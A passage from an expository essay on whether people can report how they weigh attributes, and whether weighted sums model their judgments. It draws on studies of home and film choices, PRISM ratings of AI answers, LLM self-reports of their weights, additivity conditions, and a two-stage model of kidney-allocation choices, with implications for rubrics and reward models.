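| Each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |

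About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly. The figures for films are lower, perhaps partly because real films with good plots often have good dialogue too, which makes the fitted weights less certain.

These people pass Nisbett and Wilson's test, and against stiffer competition, since the observers had seen every choice and stood to earn money. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The average prediction was a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. On this question the experts seem to have had a mistaken folk theory of their own, in which people know less about themselves than they do. (Participants were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes: between a third and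 a half got this fully right.)

Participants could have outperformed observers without introspection, by relying on theories about themselves that observers could not know, such as "I'm the kind of person who hates a small home". If so, observers who resembled the participant demographically should have done better, and so should participants with more experience of renting homes or choosing films. Neither was the case, though age, race and similar traits are only a rough guide to a person's theories about themselves.

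A more serious limitation for this question is that the task made self-knowledge easy. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. The options came already divided into named attributes, and a hundred similar choices in a row encourage people to settle on a rule, such as taking the bigger home unless the street is noisy. People can therefore accurately report a preference that they constructed during the task. Someone who adopts that rule on the third choice can report it after the hundredth, even if they had no such priority beforehand and would ignore the rule when renting a real home.

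### Stated priorities and AI answers

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined whether people reward AI answers for the qualities they say they value. They analysed 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 language models in PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues had looked for inconsistent ratings. Before their first conversation, participants rated how important it was to them that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. Up to four models then answered the same opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100.

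Chen and colleagues let the weight that person *i* gives to attribute *k* depend on the importance that the person had stated:

$$w_{ik} = \beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

*S_ik* is how important the person considered the attribute relative to the other six in the analysis, and *γ_k* is how much the weight rises with stated importance. If people's statements were unrelated to their ratings, *γ_k* would be zero.

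The result depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. When they used simple measures of the text, the average *γ* was 0.00. When they used other participants' perceptions of the model that had written the answer, such as how factual or creative they had found its answers, the average was 0.85. So if someone rated an attribute one standard deviation higher among their priorities, its weight in their ratings was 0.85 points higher. A blend of text features, chosen because they predicted people's perceptions, gave an average of 0.33.

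The 0.85 is a modest effect on a scale where a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points. It is not a correlation, and its closeness to the 0.86 for homes is a coincidence. The effect also rests on each model's general reputation, and models with a good reputation for one attribute tended to have one for all of them. Still, the effect was specific to the attribute. When Chen and colleagues fitted this measure alone, the average was 0.93, but when they paired each priority with the model's reputation for a different attribute, it fell to −0.06.

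Answer length, which the survey didn't cover, had the strongest association with ratings. Answers that were one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, after allowing for the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen. Relevance to the prompt came next at 3.69 points, while refusals and AI disclaimers were associated with 2.14 fewer points. Longer answers may also have contained more useful material, so people were not necessarily rewarding length itself.

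People's relative priorities did not show how much weight they gave to length, but their complaints did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. People can evidently say something accurate about length when it comes up in concrete terms.

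After each conversation, participants also rated how much each attribute had contributed to their choice of the best answer. These reasons closely followed their own perceptions of the answer (a standardised association of 0.55) and barely followed the text measures (0.03). Someone who chose an answer "because it was factual" had generally also rated it as factual. But participants gave both ratings at the same time, so they may have expressed one favourable impression twice. Wu's annotators justified answers they had rejected, which shows how easily people can produce reasons after the fact.

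### From cues to attributes

The findings on homes and on AI answers fit together if the attributes that people perceive are distinguished from the cues that produce those perceptions. Suppose a reader's overall score is a weighted sum of perceived attributes, and each perceived attribute is a weighted sum of cues:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, g_k, \qquad g_k = \sum_j a_{kj}\, c_j$$

Here *c_j* is the amount of cue *j* in the text, and *a_kj* is how much that cue raises the perception of attribute *k*. The cue's effective weight in the overall score is the sum of *w_k a_kj* over all attributes.

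A reader might give correctness a weight of 0.5, completeness 0.3 and clarity 0.2. If each extra unit of length makes an answer seem 0.3 more correct, 0.6 more complete and 0.1 less clear, then length has a weight of (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.6) − (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.31. The reader could state all three weights exactly without knowing that length affected their judgment.

If the reader's priorities change to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which was enough to reverse the order of Answers A and B, the weight of length moves only from 0.31 to 0.34. Length makes an answer seem both more correct and more complete, so it regains through one attribute the weight it loses through the other. That would explain why relative priorities were so weakly related to the weight of length in PRISM. The same arithmetic explains the 0.00. Chen and colleagues measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, but this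 count had almost no association with how factual people found an answer (0.01). The priority someone gives to factuality can therefore hardly affect the weight of that count.

Morris and colleagues' participants did not have to infer attributes from cues, because the table listed the size of each home. Readers of an AI answer must make that inference themselves, probably without noticing much of it, and Nisbett and Wilson's argument still applies to this step. The length of an answer may influence a reader as the position of the stockings influenced the passers-by, although length is sometimes good evidence of completeness.

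People choosing homes were also reporting on decisions they had just made, whereas PRISM participants stated general priorities before they had rated anything. PRISM has a median of only six conversations per person, too few to estimate anyone's weights. When Chen and colleagues estimated the weights separately from two halves of each person's conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.02. With estimates this noisy, even participants who knew their own weights perfectly would state weights that correlated with the estimates at only about 0.2. PRISM therefore can't establish that people lack insight into how they judge what they read. A proper test would have each person judge about a hundred texts in which researchers had varied correctness and length independently, then ask how much weight they gave to each.

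### Rubrics from experts and rubrics from reasons

An expert who writes a rubric for their own field is much like the stockbrokers. Training has taught the expert what should count, so their stated weights will probably be roughly right. A developer who wants a sound standard needn't care whether the expert found the weights by introspection or remembered them from a textbook.

A rubric line such as "factually accurate: 50 percent" names a perceived attribute but leaves out how the expert recognises it. An AI judge that takes length and a confident tone as signs of accuracy can use the expert's exact weights and still rank the answers differently. The developer should therefore have the expert score some answers on each criterion and compare those scores, as well as the totals, with the judge's. It would also help to ask the expert about concrete features, such as how long a good answer should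 be, since people seem able to report on these when asked.

The folk-theory objection applies more strongly to rubrics extracted from annotators' reasons. Judging by PRISM, such a rubric will list the qualities that annotators believed they saw. It will seldom list length or formatting, even if these influenced the ratings more than the listed qualities did, and a reward model trained on the same ratings can still reward length under the label "informative". In PRISM, a person's reasons in one half of their conversations correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 with their reasons in the other half. This consistency doesn't show that the reasons are accurate, because someone who always relied on the same general theory would be just as consistent.

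A developer could easily adapt Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders by having a language model write criteria from the prompt alone. If those criteria predict the annotators' preferences as well as the criteria extracted from their reasons do, the reasons have added nothing to common assumptions about good answers. The same check would work for *RankBuffer*, where a language model infers the criteria from ranked answers.

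The priorities people state in a survey may also do little to help predict what a particular person will prefer. Chen and colleagues' basic model, which ignored differences between participants, correctly ordered 65.8 percent of pairs of unseen answers. They added stated priorities in four ways, and none produced a detectable improvement. Adding people's concrete requests raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what participants had in common raised it by 1.11.

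### Language models' reports of their own weights

Researchers can also ask an AI judge what it weighs. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with random weights on five attributes. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat and was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training included examples of choices but never the weights. When the researchers later asked for the weights in a separate conversation, the models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that regression recovered from their choices. Without the training, the same models could rely only on common sense, and the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so plausible guessing does not explain the result.

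Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters that those examples did not cover. It also helped the models report priorities that the researchers had not trained into them, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect, because learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught them to state those weights. The experiment presented the options as lists of separate attributes, much like the tables of homes, so it does not show whether an AI judge can report how much length affects its essay scores. A developer can measure that effect without asking the judge, by having it score thousands of pairs of answers that differ in little except length.

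## Do people combine attributes by adding them up?

A weight describes someone's judgment only if that person combines attributes by adding them up. A reader may sincerely say that correctness counts for half and still reject any answer with a serious mistake, and a weight of one half will not reproduce those judgments. Around 1960, economists and psychologists began to work out which preferences a sum can represent. Sums can represent more preferences than the weighted sum in the first section suggests, but they cannot represent some ordinary ways of judging.

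### When a preference can be written as a sum

Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give the general form:

$$a \succsim b \iff \sum_k v_k(a_k) \ge \sum_k v_k(b_k)$$

The left side means the person finds answer *a* at least as good as answer *b*. The score of *a* on attribute *k* is *a_k*, and the function *v_k* turns that score into value. In a linear weighted sum, each *v_k* is a straight line, so each extra point on an attribute adds the same value. In the general form, *v_k* can curve or jump, but it must depend only on attribute *k*.

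The main requirement is preferential independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain in their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives. Take any group *I* of attributes, and let *c* and *d* be two settings of all the other attributes:

$$(a_I, c) \succsim (b_I, c) \text{ for some } c \;\Rightarrow\; (a_I, d) \succsim (b_I, d) \text{ for every } d$$

For example, if two answers are equally clear, which one a person prefers must not depend on how clear they both are. In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) explain the condition as a requirement that trade-offs within a group of attributes not depend on the levels of attributes outside it. Someone who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates the condition, because the better wine depends on the dish.

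Independence alone is not quite enough. In a 1971 treatise on measurement, David Krantz and colleagues set out the other conditions needed. In the table, ~ means "equally good".

| Condition | In plain words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, transitive order | The person can rank any two answers, and the rankings never run in a circle | *a* ≿ *b* or *b* ≿ *a*; if *a* ≿ *b* and *b* ≿ *c*, then *a* ≿ *c* |
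| Restricted solvability | If one level of clarity makes an answer better than *b* and another makes it worse, some level makes the two equal | If (*p_k*, *c*) ≿ *b* ≿ (*q_k*, *c*), then (*r_k*, *c*) ~ *b* for some *r_k* |
| Archimedean condition | Enough equal small steps in value will exceed any gap | For any step δ > 0 and gap Δ, *n*δ > Δ for some whole number *n* |
| Thomsen condition (needed only with two attributes) | If two trade-offs each leave the person indifferent, so does their combination | If (*x*₁, *x*₂) ~ (*y*₁, *y*₂) and (*y*₁, *z*₂) ~ (*z*₁, *x*₂), then (*x*₁, *z*₂) ~ (*z*₁, *y*₂) |

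Solvability usually fails for rubrics that allow only a few marks, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, and independence then no longer guarantees a sum. Imagine a reader who makes these four choices:

- right but thin over partly right and fairly complete
- partly right and fairly complete over wrong but full
- partly right and full over right and fairly complete
- wrong but fairly complete over partly right and thin

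The first two choices imply that "right but thin" has a higher total than "wrong but full". Adding the inequalities for the last two gives the opposite. Even so, this reader could still prefer more correctness and more completeness in every case. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a practical test in which a researcher writes each recorded choice as an inequality between unknown values, then uses linear programming to check whether any values satisfy all the inequalities.

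### Cutoffs, priorities and counting

Consider a judge who rejects any answer scoring below 7 on correctness and otherwise adds the scores for correctness, completeness and clarity. This judge prefers (7, 3, 3) to (6, 9, 7), because the second answer fails the cutoff. The same judge prefers (8, 9, 7) to (9, 3, 3), because both pass and the totals are 24 and 15. In each pair, one answer leads by 1 point on correctness and trails by 6 on completeness and 4 on clarity. A linear sum would therefore need

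$$w_1 > 6w_2 + 4w_3 \quad \text{and} \quad w_1 < 6w_2 + 4w_3$$

which is impossible. A sum with a step in the correctness scale has no such difficulty. If every answer with at least 7 for correctness gets a bonus of 20, the totals are 33 against 22 in the first pair and 44 against 35 in the second. On scales from 0 to 10, this bonus puts every answer that passes above every answer that fails.

The step works only if the judge will accept any ranking of the rejected answers. If the judge considers them all equally worthless, (6, 9, 7) ties with (6, 3, 3) while (8, 9, 7) still beats (8, 3, 3). Independence then fails, and no sum can represent the judge's rankings. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, setting the weighted sum to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) considers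 a milder change, which gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Both designs keep easy criteria from making up for a missed critical one, which is a reasonable way for a reward to work whether or not people judge this way.

A weighted sum can reproduce the choices of someone who decides on the most important attribute and uses the others only to break ties, although this person can appear even less to be adding. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, weights of 121, 11 and 1 reproduce the rule exactly, because each point on the most important attribute adds 121, while completeness and clarity together can add at most 120.

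Counting the attributes that favour each option differs from adding up scores because it can produce circular preferences. By this count, Answer B from the first section beats Answer A by two attributes to one, since it is more complete and clearer. But if three answers have scores of (9, 6, 3), (6, 3, 9) and (3, 9, 6), the first beats the second on two attributes, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. No single score per answer can represent these preferences, whether it is calculated by addition or otherwise.

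### When one attribute changes the value of another

A warm tone can improve a correct answer and make a wrong one worse, because readers may trust a friendly mistake more readily. For a sum to represent a judge who thinks so, the value of a warm tone must exceed that of a cool one when the answer is correct:

$$v_1(\text{correct}) + v_2(\text{warm}) > v_1(\text{correct}) + v_2(\text{cool})$$

For wrong answers, the judge's preference requires

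$$v_1(\text{wrong}) + v_2(\text{cool}) > v_1(\text{wrong}) + v_2(\text{warm})$$

The correctness terms cancel, which implies that a warm answer is worth both more and less than a cool one. Rescaling correctness and warmth separately, even nonlinearly, cannot remove this contradiction.

A developer could let the weight on warmth depend on correctness. ArmoRM's gating layer can't do this, because it sets the weights from the prompt alone. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a related approach, representing the dependencies between criteria as a graph and using them to adjust the criterion scores before adding them up.

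Another remedy is to choose better attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision analysts blame nearly all failures of independence on poorly chosen attributes. "Warm tone" might become "a tone that suits the reliability of the content", which is good in every answer. But whoever scores that attribute must also judge correctness, so the attributes are no longer scored separately.

If one attribute changes only the size of another's effect, a sum may still reproduce a judge's preferences, though adding the ordinary scores may not. A judge who multiplies correctness by clarity prefers (4, 4), worth 16, to both (9, 1) and (1, 9), worth 9 each. No positive weights on these scores give (4, 4) the highest total, but adding their logarithms does, at 2.77 against 2.20. However, a judge who rates correctness alone will report a 4 or a 9, not a logarithm.

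Smith and Dyer illustrate this point with a person who values health by multiplying its quality by the square root of years lived and by a function of yearly consumption. If asked what quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6. But the midpoint on a correct additive scale is about 0.45, so adding up scores based on the natural answers can rank the options wrongly.

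A rubric that scores each attribute separately and adds the scores therefore relies on two conditions besides independence. Difference independence means that the size of an improvement on one attribute does not depend on the other attributes. Difference consistency means that judgments about the size of improvements agree with the person's preferences.

Psychologists have found interactions of both kinds in judgments of people. In *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, Landy, Piazza and Goodwin asked 99 students for their overall impression of people described by two traits. Sociability improved impressions of moral people by 1.97 standard deviations and of immoral people by 1.12. Competence improved them by 1.88 and 1.20. Both benefits were smaller for immoral people but still positive, so a sum on suitable scales could still put the four combinations in the right order.

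In another of their experiments, 113 students said which traits they would prefer a person to have. They wanted moral people to be sociable and competent, but preferred immoral people to be neither. No sum can represent this pattern, which has the same form as the tone example. Landy and colleagues suggest that the question about preferences made students think about what an immoral person might do with charm or skill. If so, the way a question is asked can affect whether a sum fits at all, as well as which weights fit best.

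The value of an attribute in an AI answer can also depend on the prompt. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analysed more than 7,500 conversations and found that users who wrote more toxic prompts rated toxic answers higher. A gating layer can represent that pattern.

### Which rules do people use?

People use several rules, and the mixture changes with the task. Only 40 percent of Morris and colleagues' participants used full weighting. Relying on a single attribute was common with homes but much rarer with films, at 15 percent. The researchers' models excluded interactions between attributes, so they could not have identified someone who judged tone as in the example above.

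The Psychonomic Society's article *Weighting or besting?* shows how two of these rules can lead to different choices. Two hotels tie on price, which has a weight of 10. On the next attribute, which has a weight of 6, Hotel A scores 5 and Hotel B scores 7. Hotel A scores 5 points higher on each of two other attributes, which have weights of 3 and 1. A's weighted sum is therefore higher by −12 + 15 + 5 = 8 points. Someone who decides by the most important attribute on which the hotels differ, a rule known as take-the-best, would choose B.

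The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* uses the example to introduce *Fast and effective*, an experiment by Brusovansky and colleagues. Twenty-six people each made 600 quick choices between job candidates, at about 1.5 seconds per choice. The researchers classified 59 percent of participants as using a weighted sum and 29 percent as using take-the-best. This is good evidence that people can add without slow, deliberate arithmetic. But the experimenters specified the weights, so the result doesn't show that people add when they choose their own weights.

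Shoppers may use different rules at different stages. *Advancing Non-Compensatory Choice Models* describes research in which consumers first screen out unacceptable products and then make trade-offs among the rest. But Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) reviewed studies of which products people seriously consider and found that models without trade-offs performed better in only some of them. People also tend to eliminate options by a single attribute more often when they have many to choose from. If this holds for AI answers, annotators should use cutoffs more often when ranking seven answers than when comparing two.

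### One answer at a time, or one attribute at a time?

People who add can work in two orders. They can form an overall value for each answer and compare the totals, or compare the answers on each attribute and add up the differences. In an additive model, both orders give the same result:

$$\sum_k v_k(a_k) - \sum_k v_k(b_k) = \sum_k \left[v_k(a_k) - v_k(b_k)\right]$$

Choices alone therefore can't show whether people first compare attributes across options or first combine the attributes within each option, so researchers also study eye movements, response times and brain activity. The results conflict. *Risky decisions are influenced by individual attributes* (Lee, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023) cites one eye-tracking study in which people compared first and others in which they combined first. In a mouse-tracking study, some people did one and some did the other.

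Lee and his co-authors had 40 men choose between gambles, such as a 90 percent chance of €20 and a 30 percent chance of €60. They fitted models to the choices, response times and mouse movements. Models in which people compare both overall values and separate attributes fitted best for an estimated 54 percent of participants. Among the 13 who were neither averse to risk nor drawn to it, models based only on overall value fitted best for 73 percent.

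This experiment does not fully separate the order of comparison from the combination rule. The overall value of a gamble is money multiplied by probability, while the model that compares attributes adds a weighted difference in money to a weighted difference in probability. Someone who added up a total for each gamble would fit the second model just as well. A more informative result is that models in which a standout number changed the influence of the options or their attributes fitted best for 63 percent of participants. Whether a number stands out depends on both gambles, so a value formed from one gamble alone could not produce this effect.

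Studies of monkeys suggest that they compare options attribute by attribute. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, two rhesus monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of receiving them. Their choices and brain recordings both pointed to this kind of comparison. *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons* reaches the same conclusion. In *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, people who spoke their thoughts aloud while choosing between two health programmes also went back and forth between them, attribute by attribute. All these tasks made such comparisons easy by displaying the attributes separately, which an essay does not do.

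Sripada (2026) defends the idea that people assign options an overall value in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. Activity in some brain regions rises with the value of goods as different as food and money, and predicts how people trade them off. Sripada also points out that leading models of choice add up comparisons on separate attributes, which requires a common scale of value. People may therefore compare attributes first and still combine the results into something like an overall value.

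Reward models can also work in either way. The usual reward model scores one answer at a time, as does the standard rubric formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. An AI judge that reads two answers together and names the winner can compare them on each attribute, though its verdict doesn't show whether it did. The two designs differ in form:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(f(a, b)\big)$$

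The second form includes the first as a special case. It can also represent circular preferences, or attributes that gain weight only when the answers appear side by side, as the number of entries did with Hsee's dictionaries. But a developer who needs one number for each answer must find a way to turn verdicts that may be circular into scores.

Researchers can also compare attributes across answers after people have voted. *GeoArena* (2025), a test of how well AI models identify where a photograph was taken, adds style features to a Bradley-Terry analysis of human votes. Longer explanations tended to win (a coefficient of 0.526), while headings counted slightly against an answer (−0.153). If such features enter the analysis as plain differences between two answers, it is equivalent to scoring each answer separately.

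### When a sum predicts people who do not add

Defenders of the weighted sum can accept most of this and reply that additive models still predict non-additive judges well. Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, tested this claim on people choosing apartments from sets of different sizes. They expected an additive model to predict less accurately as people made fewer trade-offs. The model's weights changed with set size, as expected, but they found no loss of accuracy.

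Different rules for combining attributes often choose the same option. If good qualities tend to occur together, the option that is best on the most important attribute usually also has the highest total. *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* found that eliminating options one attribute at a time worked well under many conditions for people whose true preferences were linear, though less well when strengths could easily offset weaknesses. So if a sum predicts someone's choices, that is only weak evidence that the person adds up attributes.

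Adding up attributes should predict people's judgments less well when the attributes conflict. But *Correlation Conflict and Choice* (1993) predicts that people make more trade-offs when a high score on one attribute tends to come with a low score on another. If so, people would come closest to adding in the cases where the different rules for combining attributes disagree most.

How often a sum fails also depends on what share of answers pass the judge's correctness cutoff. If 90 percent pass, both answers pass in 81 percent of random pairs, and in those pairs an equally weighted sum always agrees with the judge. In another 18 percent, one answer passes and one fails, and the sum disagrees with the judge only if the failing answer has the higher total. But if only half the answers pass, these mixed pairs make up 50 percent of all pairs.

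An additive score that rewards warmth can have high overall accuracy and still fail completely on one group of answers. Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers that differ only in tone, and prefers the warmer answer when both are correct but the less warm one when both are wrong. If both answers are correct in 90 percent of the pairs and wrong in the rest, the score agrees with the judge on that 90 percent and disagrees on every pair of wrong answers. On a harder set of questions, where both answers are wrong in half the pairs, the same score would be right only half the time.

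## Must a model follow the steps of human judgment to predict it?

A weighted sum can predict people's choices even when they don't choose by weighting and adding, so an accurate prediction reveals little about how they think. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, illustrated this with an analogy from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures. When aragonite turns into calcite, mineralogists call the result a paramorph. Hoffman called a formula for someone's judgments a paramorphic representation because it can likewise describe the judgments correctly without establishing the process that produced them.

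Even a formula that predicts every judgment does not settle how the judge thinks. Hoffman gives two formulas for combining scores *X* and *Y*:

$$J = X + Y \qquad \text{and} \qquad J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

For positive scores the two formulas give the same number, because the expression under the root is (*X* + *Y*)². Nobody could tell from the verdicts whether a judge had added the scores or had squared, multiplied and taken a root. Hoffman did not think this mattered much, because a scientific model has to predict and to yield further testable predictions, but need not resemble anything inside the judge.

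In one of Hoffman's cases, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist said that some scores mattered only in pairs and most mattered only when they were extreme. Hoffman turned this description into a formula that multiplied some scores together and gave extra weight to extreme values. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while those of a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that this was a sample of one. Hoffman's formula may also have been a poor translation of the description, since the psychologist never mentioned multiplication.

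Regression can even give weight to information that the judge never saw. Suppose someone's judgments correlate at 0.4 with one score and at zero with a second, and the two scores correlate at 0.707. The best-fitting weights are 0.8 and −0.566. The second weight would be the same even if the judge had never seen the second score. That score improves the prediction only by cancelling a part of the first score that did not affect the judgments. Hoffman's remedy multiplies each weight by that score's own correlation with the judgments, then divides by the squared correlation between the formula's predictions and the judgments. The two scores then get relative weights of 1 and 0. A developer who reads fitted weights as an annotator's priorities needs a check like this.

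### Why different rules fit equally well

In their 1974 paper testing random weights, Dawes and Corrigan also reviewed the uses of weighted sums. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, researchers use them to aid a decision-maker, compete with one, represent one "paramorphically", or replace one. A reward model replaces annotators, and prediction may be enough for that purpose. Developers who want to show people how a verdict came about are using the model to represent annotators as well.

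The similarity between totals that makes exact weights unimportant for prediction also makes them hard to recover. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares *X* + 2*Y* with 2*X* + *Y*. These reverse the priorities, but the totals still correlate at 0.80 when *X* and *Y* are unrelated. If *X* and *Y* have the same spread and correlate at ρ, the correlation between the totals is

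$$r = \frac{4 + 5\rho}{5 + 4\rho}$$

If the scores are also normally distributed, the two sets of weights put a share arccos(*r*)/π of random pairs in different orders.

| Correlation between *X* and *Y* | Correlation between the totals | Pairs in different orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |

If correctness and completeness correlate at 0.8, only 7 percent of pairs would show which of the two an annotator puts first. These tend to be close pairs, on which annotators are least consistent.

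Different combination rules can be just as hard to tell apart. Dawes describes an experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson assigned values to ellipses by the formula *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where the letters stand for size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is an interaction, so the effect of each property depends on the other two. Yet a sum of the three properties correlated at 0.97 with the values. Because the experimenters set the rule themselves, we know that a researcher who judged by fit alone would have got it wrong.

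*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) gives several reasons why a weighted sum can approximate other rules. The approximation is good for most rules if more of each attribute is always better, whatever the values of the other attributes. Errors in the attribute scores make it better still. Dawes and Mark Gold studied a rule that accepts only cases above a cutoff on both of two attributes. On a graph, the accepted cases fill a region with a sharp corner. As error in the scores increased, the best boundary became a curve and eventually came close to a straight line, which is the kind of boundary a weighted sum produces.

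For example, suppose an annotator accepts an answer only if correctness and completeness are both at least 7, and the true scores differ from the recorded ones by a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. An answer with recorded scores of 7.5 and 7.5 has a 48 percent chance of passing, and one with 7 and 9 has a 49 percent chance. To the developer, higher completeness seems to make up for lower correctness, although the annotator doesn't let one offset the other. Dawes concluded that weighted sums are valuable in practice but "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit the data too easily.

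### A model with two stages

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) want a model that predicts people's choices and also follows their reasoning. They study how people choose which patient should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, one participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human". Participants also described shortcuts, such as considering whether a patient had dependents but not how many.

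Their model works in two stages.

1. An editing rule turns each feature of a patient into a score. It can ignore the feature, apply a threshold, or give less and less credit for each further unit. The researchers learn these rules separately for each person.
2. A fixed rule adds up the edited scores for each patient and turns the difference between the totals into a choice.

In the probabilistic version, the chance of choosing patient *a* over patient *b* is

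$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\left(\sum_k \left[h_k(a_k) - h_k(b_k)\right]\right)$$

where *h_k* is the editing rule for feature *k*. For someone who asks only whether a patient has dependents, *h_k* might be 0 for none and 1 for any other number. The rule for one feature may also depend on another, so that extra years of life count only for patients without dependents.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from five axioms about choice probabilities.

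- **Complementarity.** Swapping the two patients' positions doesn't affect who is chosen, so *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) = 1 − *P*(*b* ≻ *a*).
- **Weak transitivity.** The probabilities for *a* over *b* and for *b* over *c* determine the probability for *a* over *c*. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, for instance, two probabilities of 73 percent imply a third of 88 percent.
- **Codomain span.** For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, some other patient would produce exactly that probability. This is a technical condition that rules out gaps.
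- **Noninteractive compositionality.** The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each alone.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality.** This relaxes the previous axiom by allowing a few chosen features to alter the effects of the others.

Complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span together imply that each patient has a single score and that choices depend only on the difference between two patients' scores. Adding noninteractive compositionality implies that each score is a sum of one part per feature. This gives the general additive form from the previous section, with an S-shaped curve to allow for inconsistency. The conditional axiom lets the parts depend on the chosen features.

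Cousins and colleagues present their axioms as weaker than those of classical choice theory, and point out that weak transitivity does not assume a single underlying score. But their theorem derives such a score from that axiom and the other two together. The model therefore excludes circular preferences and any effect of a third option on how two others are ranked, both of which psychologists have observed.

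They tested the model on the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected from 15 people in one study and 40 in the other. Each person had made over 300 usable choices between patients described by four or five features. They trained a separate model for each person on 70 percent of the choices and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times. They also simulated five judges with known rules. The table shows the average share of choices each method predicted correctly.

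| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Sum of flexible curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Drift-diffusion model, which also uses response times | 0.89 | 0.88 | not tested |

### Did the participants judge in two stages?

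These results don't show that people judged in two stages. On the real choices, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point ahead of an ordinary weighted sum, and each method's accuracy varied by about five or six points. If accuracy were evidence of how people judge, it would support the weighted sum almost as well. Something other than process also seems to affect accuracy. The flexible curves belong to nearly the same family as the two-stage model but predicted less well, perhaps because they weren't required to rise or fall steadily.

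The models had few ways to differ on the kidney data because most features had only three values, such as 0, 1 or 2 dependents. If a straight line matches a rule at the lowest and highest values, the two can differ only at the middle value. Thresholds and curves could matter more for features with many values, or for essays.

The axioms can't identify the steps either, because they concern only the probabilities of choices, not what happens in a person's head. Cousins and colleagues prove that, for a countable set of options, any pattern of choices that satisfies complementarity can be written in two steps: assigning each option a number, then applying a rule to the difference between the numbers. Their method works even for rock, paper, scissors. If rock is 1, paper is 2 and scissors is 4, the differences are 1 between paper and rock, 2 between scissors and paper, and 3 between scissors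 and rock. A rule that favours the larger number for differences of 1 and 2, but the smaller number for a difference of 3, reproduces the game exactly, though no player thinks this way. The two-step form adds a constraint on choices only when the researchers restrict both steps, as they do by fixing the second and requiring the editing rules to be monotonic.

The simulated judges provide better evidence for the method, since their rules are known. One judge gave a patient a point for having any dependents, a point for waiting more than six years and a point for standing to gain more years of life than the other patient, with some random noise. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds and predicted 76 percent of the choices, compared with 74 percent for a weighted sum. It had no advantage for a judge who counted how many features favoured each patient. Counting can produce circular preferences,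 which may be why a model with one score per patient gained nothing there. Yet the researchers cite shortcuts like counting as a reason for building such models.

A participant called P4 shows what the extra structure can offer. According to the fitted model, P4 cared mainly about dependents and alcohol, treated one dependent almost like two, and considered years of life gained only when a patient had no dependents. The model predicted 78 percent of P4's choices, while a weighted sum predicted 76 percent and showed neither the threshold nor the dependence between features. This description might be wrong. A researcher could test it by showing P4 pairs of patients who all have dependents and differ only in years gained. If P4 reliably chose the patient with more years to gain, the model would be wrong about when P4 considers years gained.

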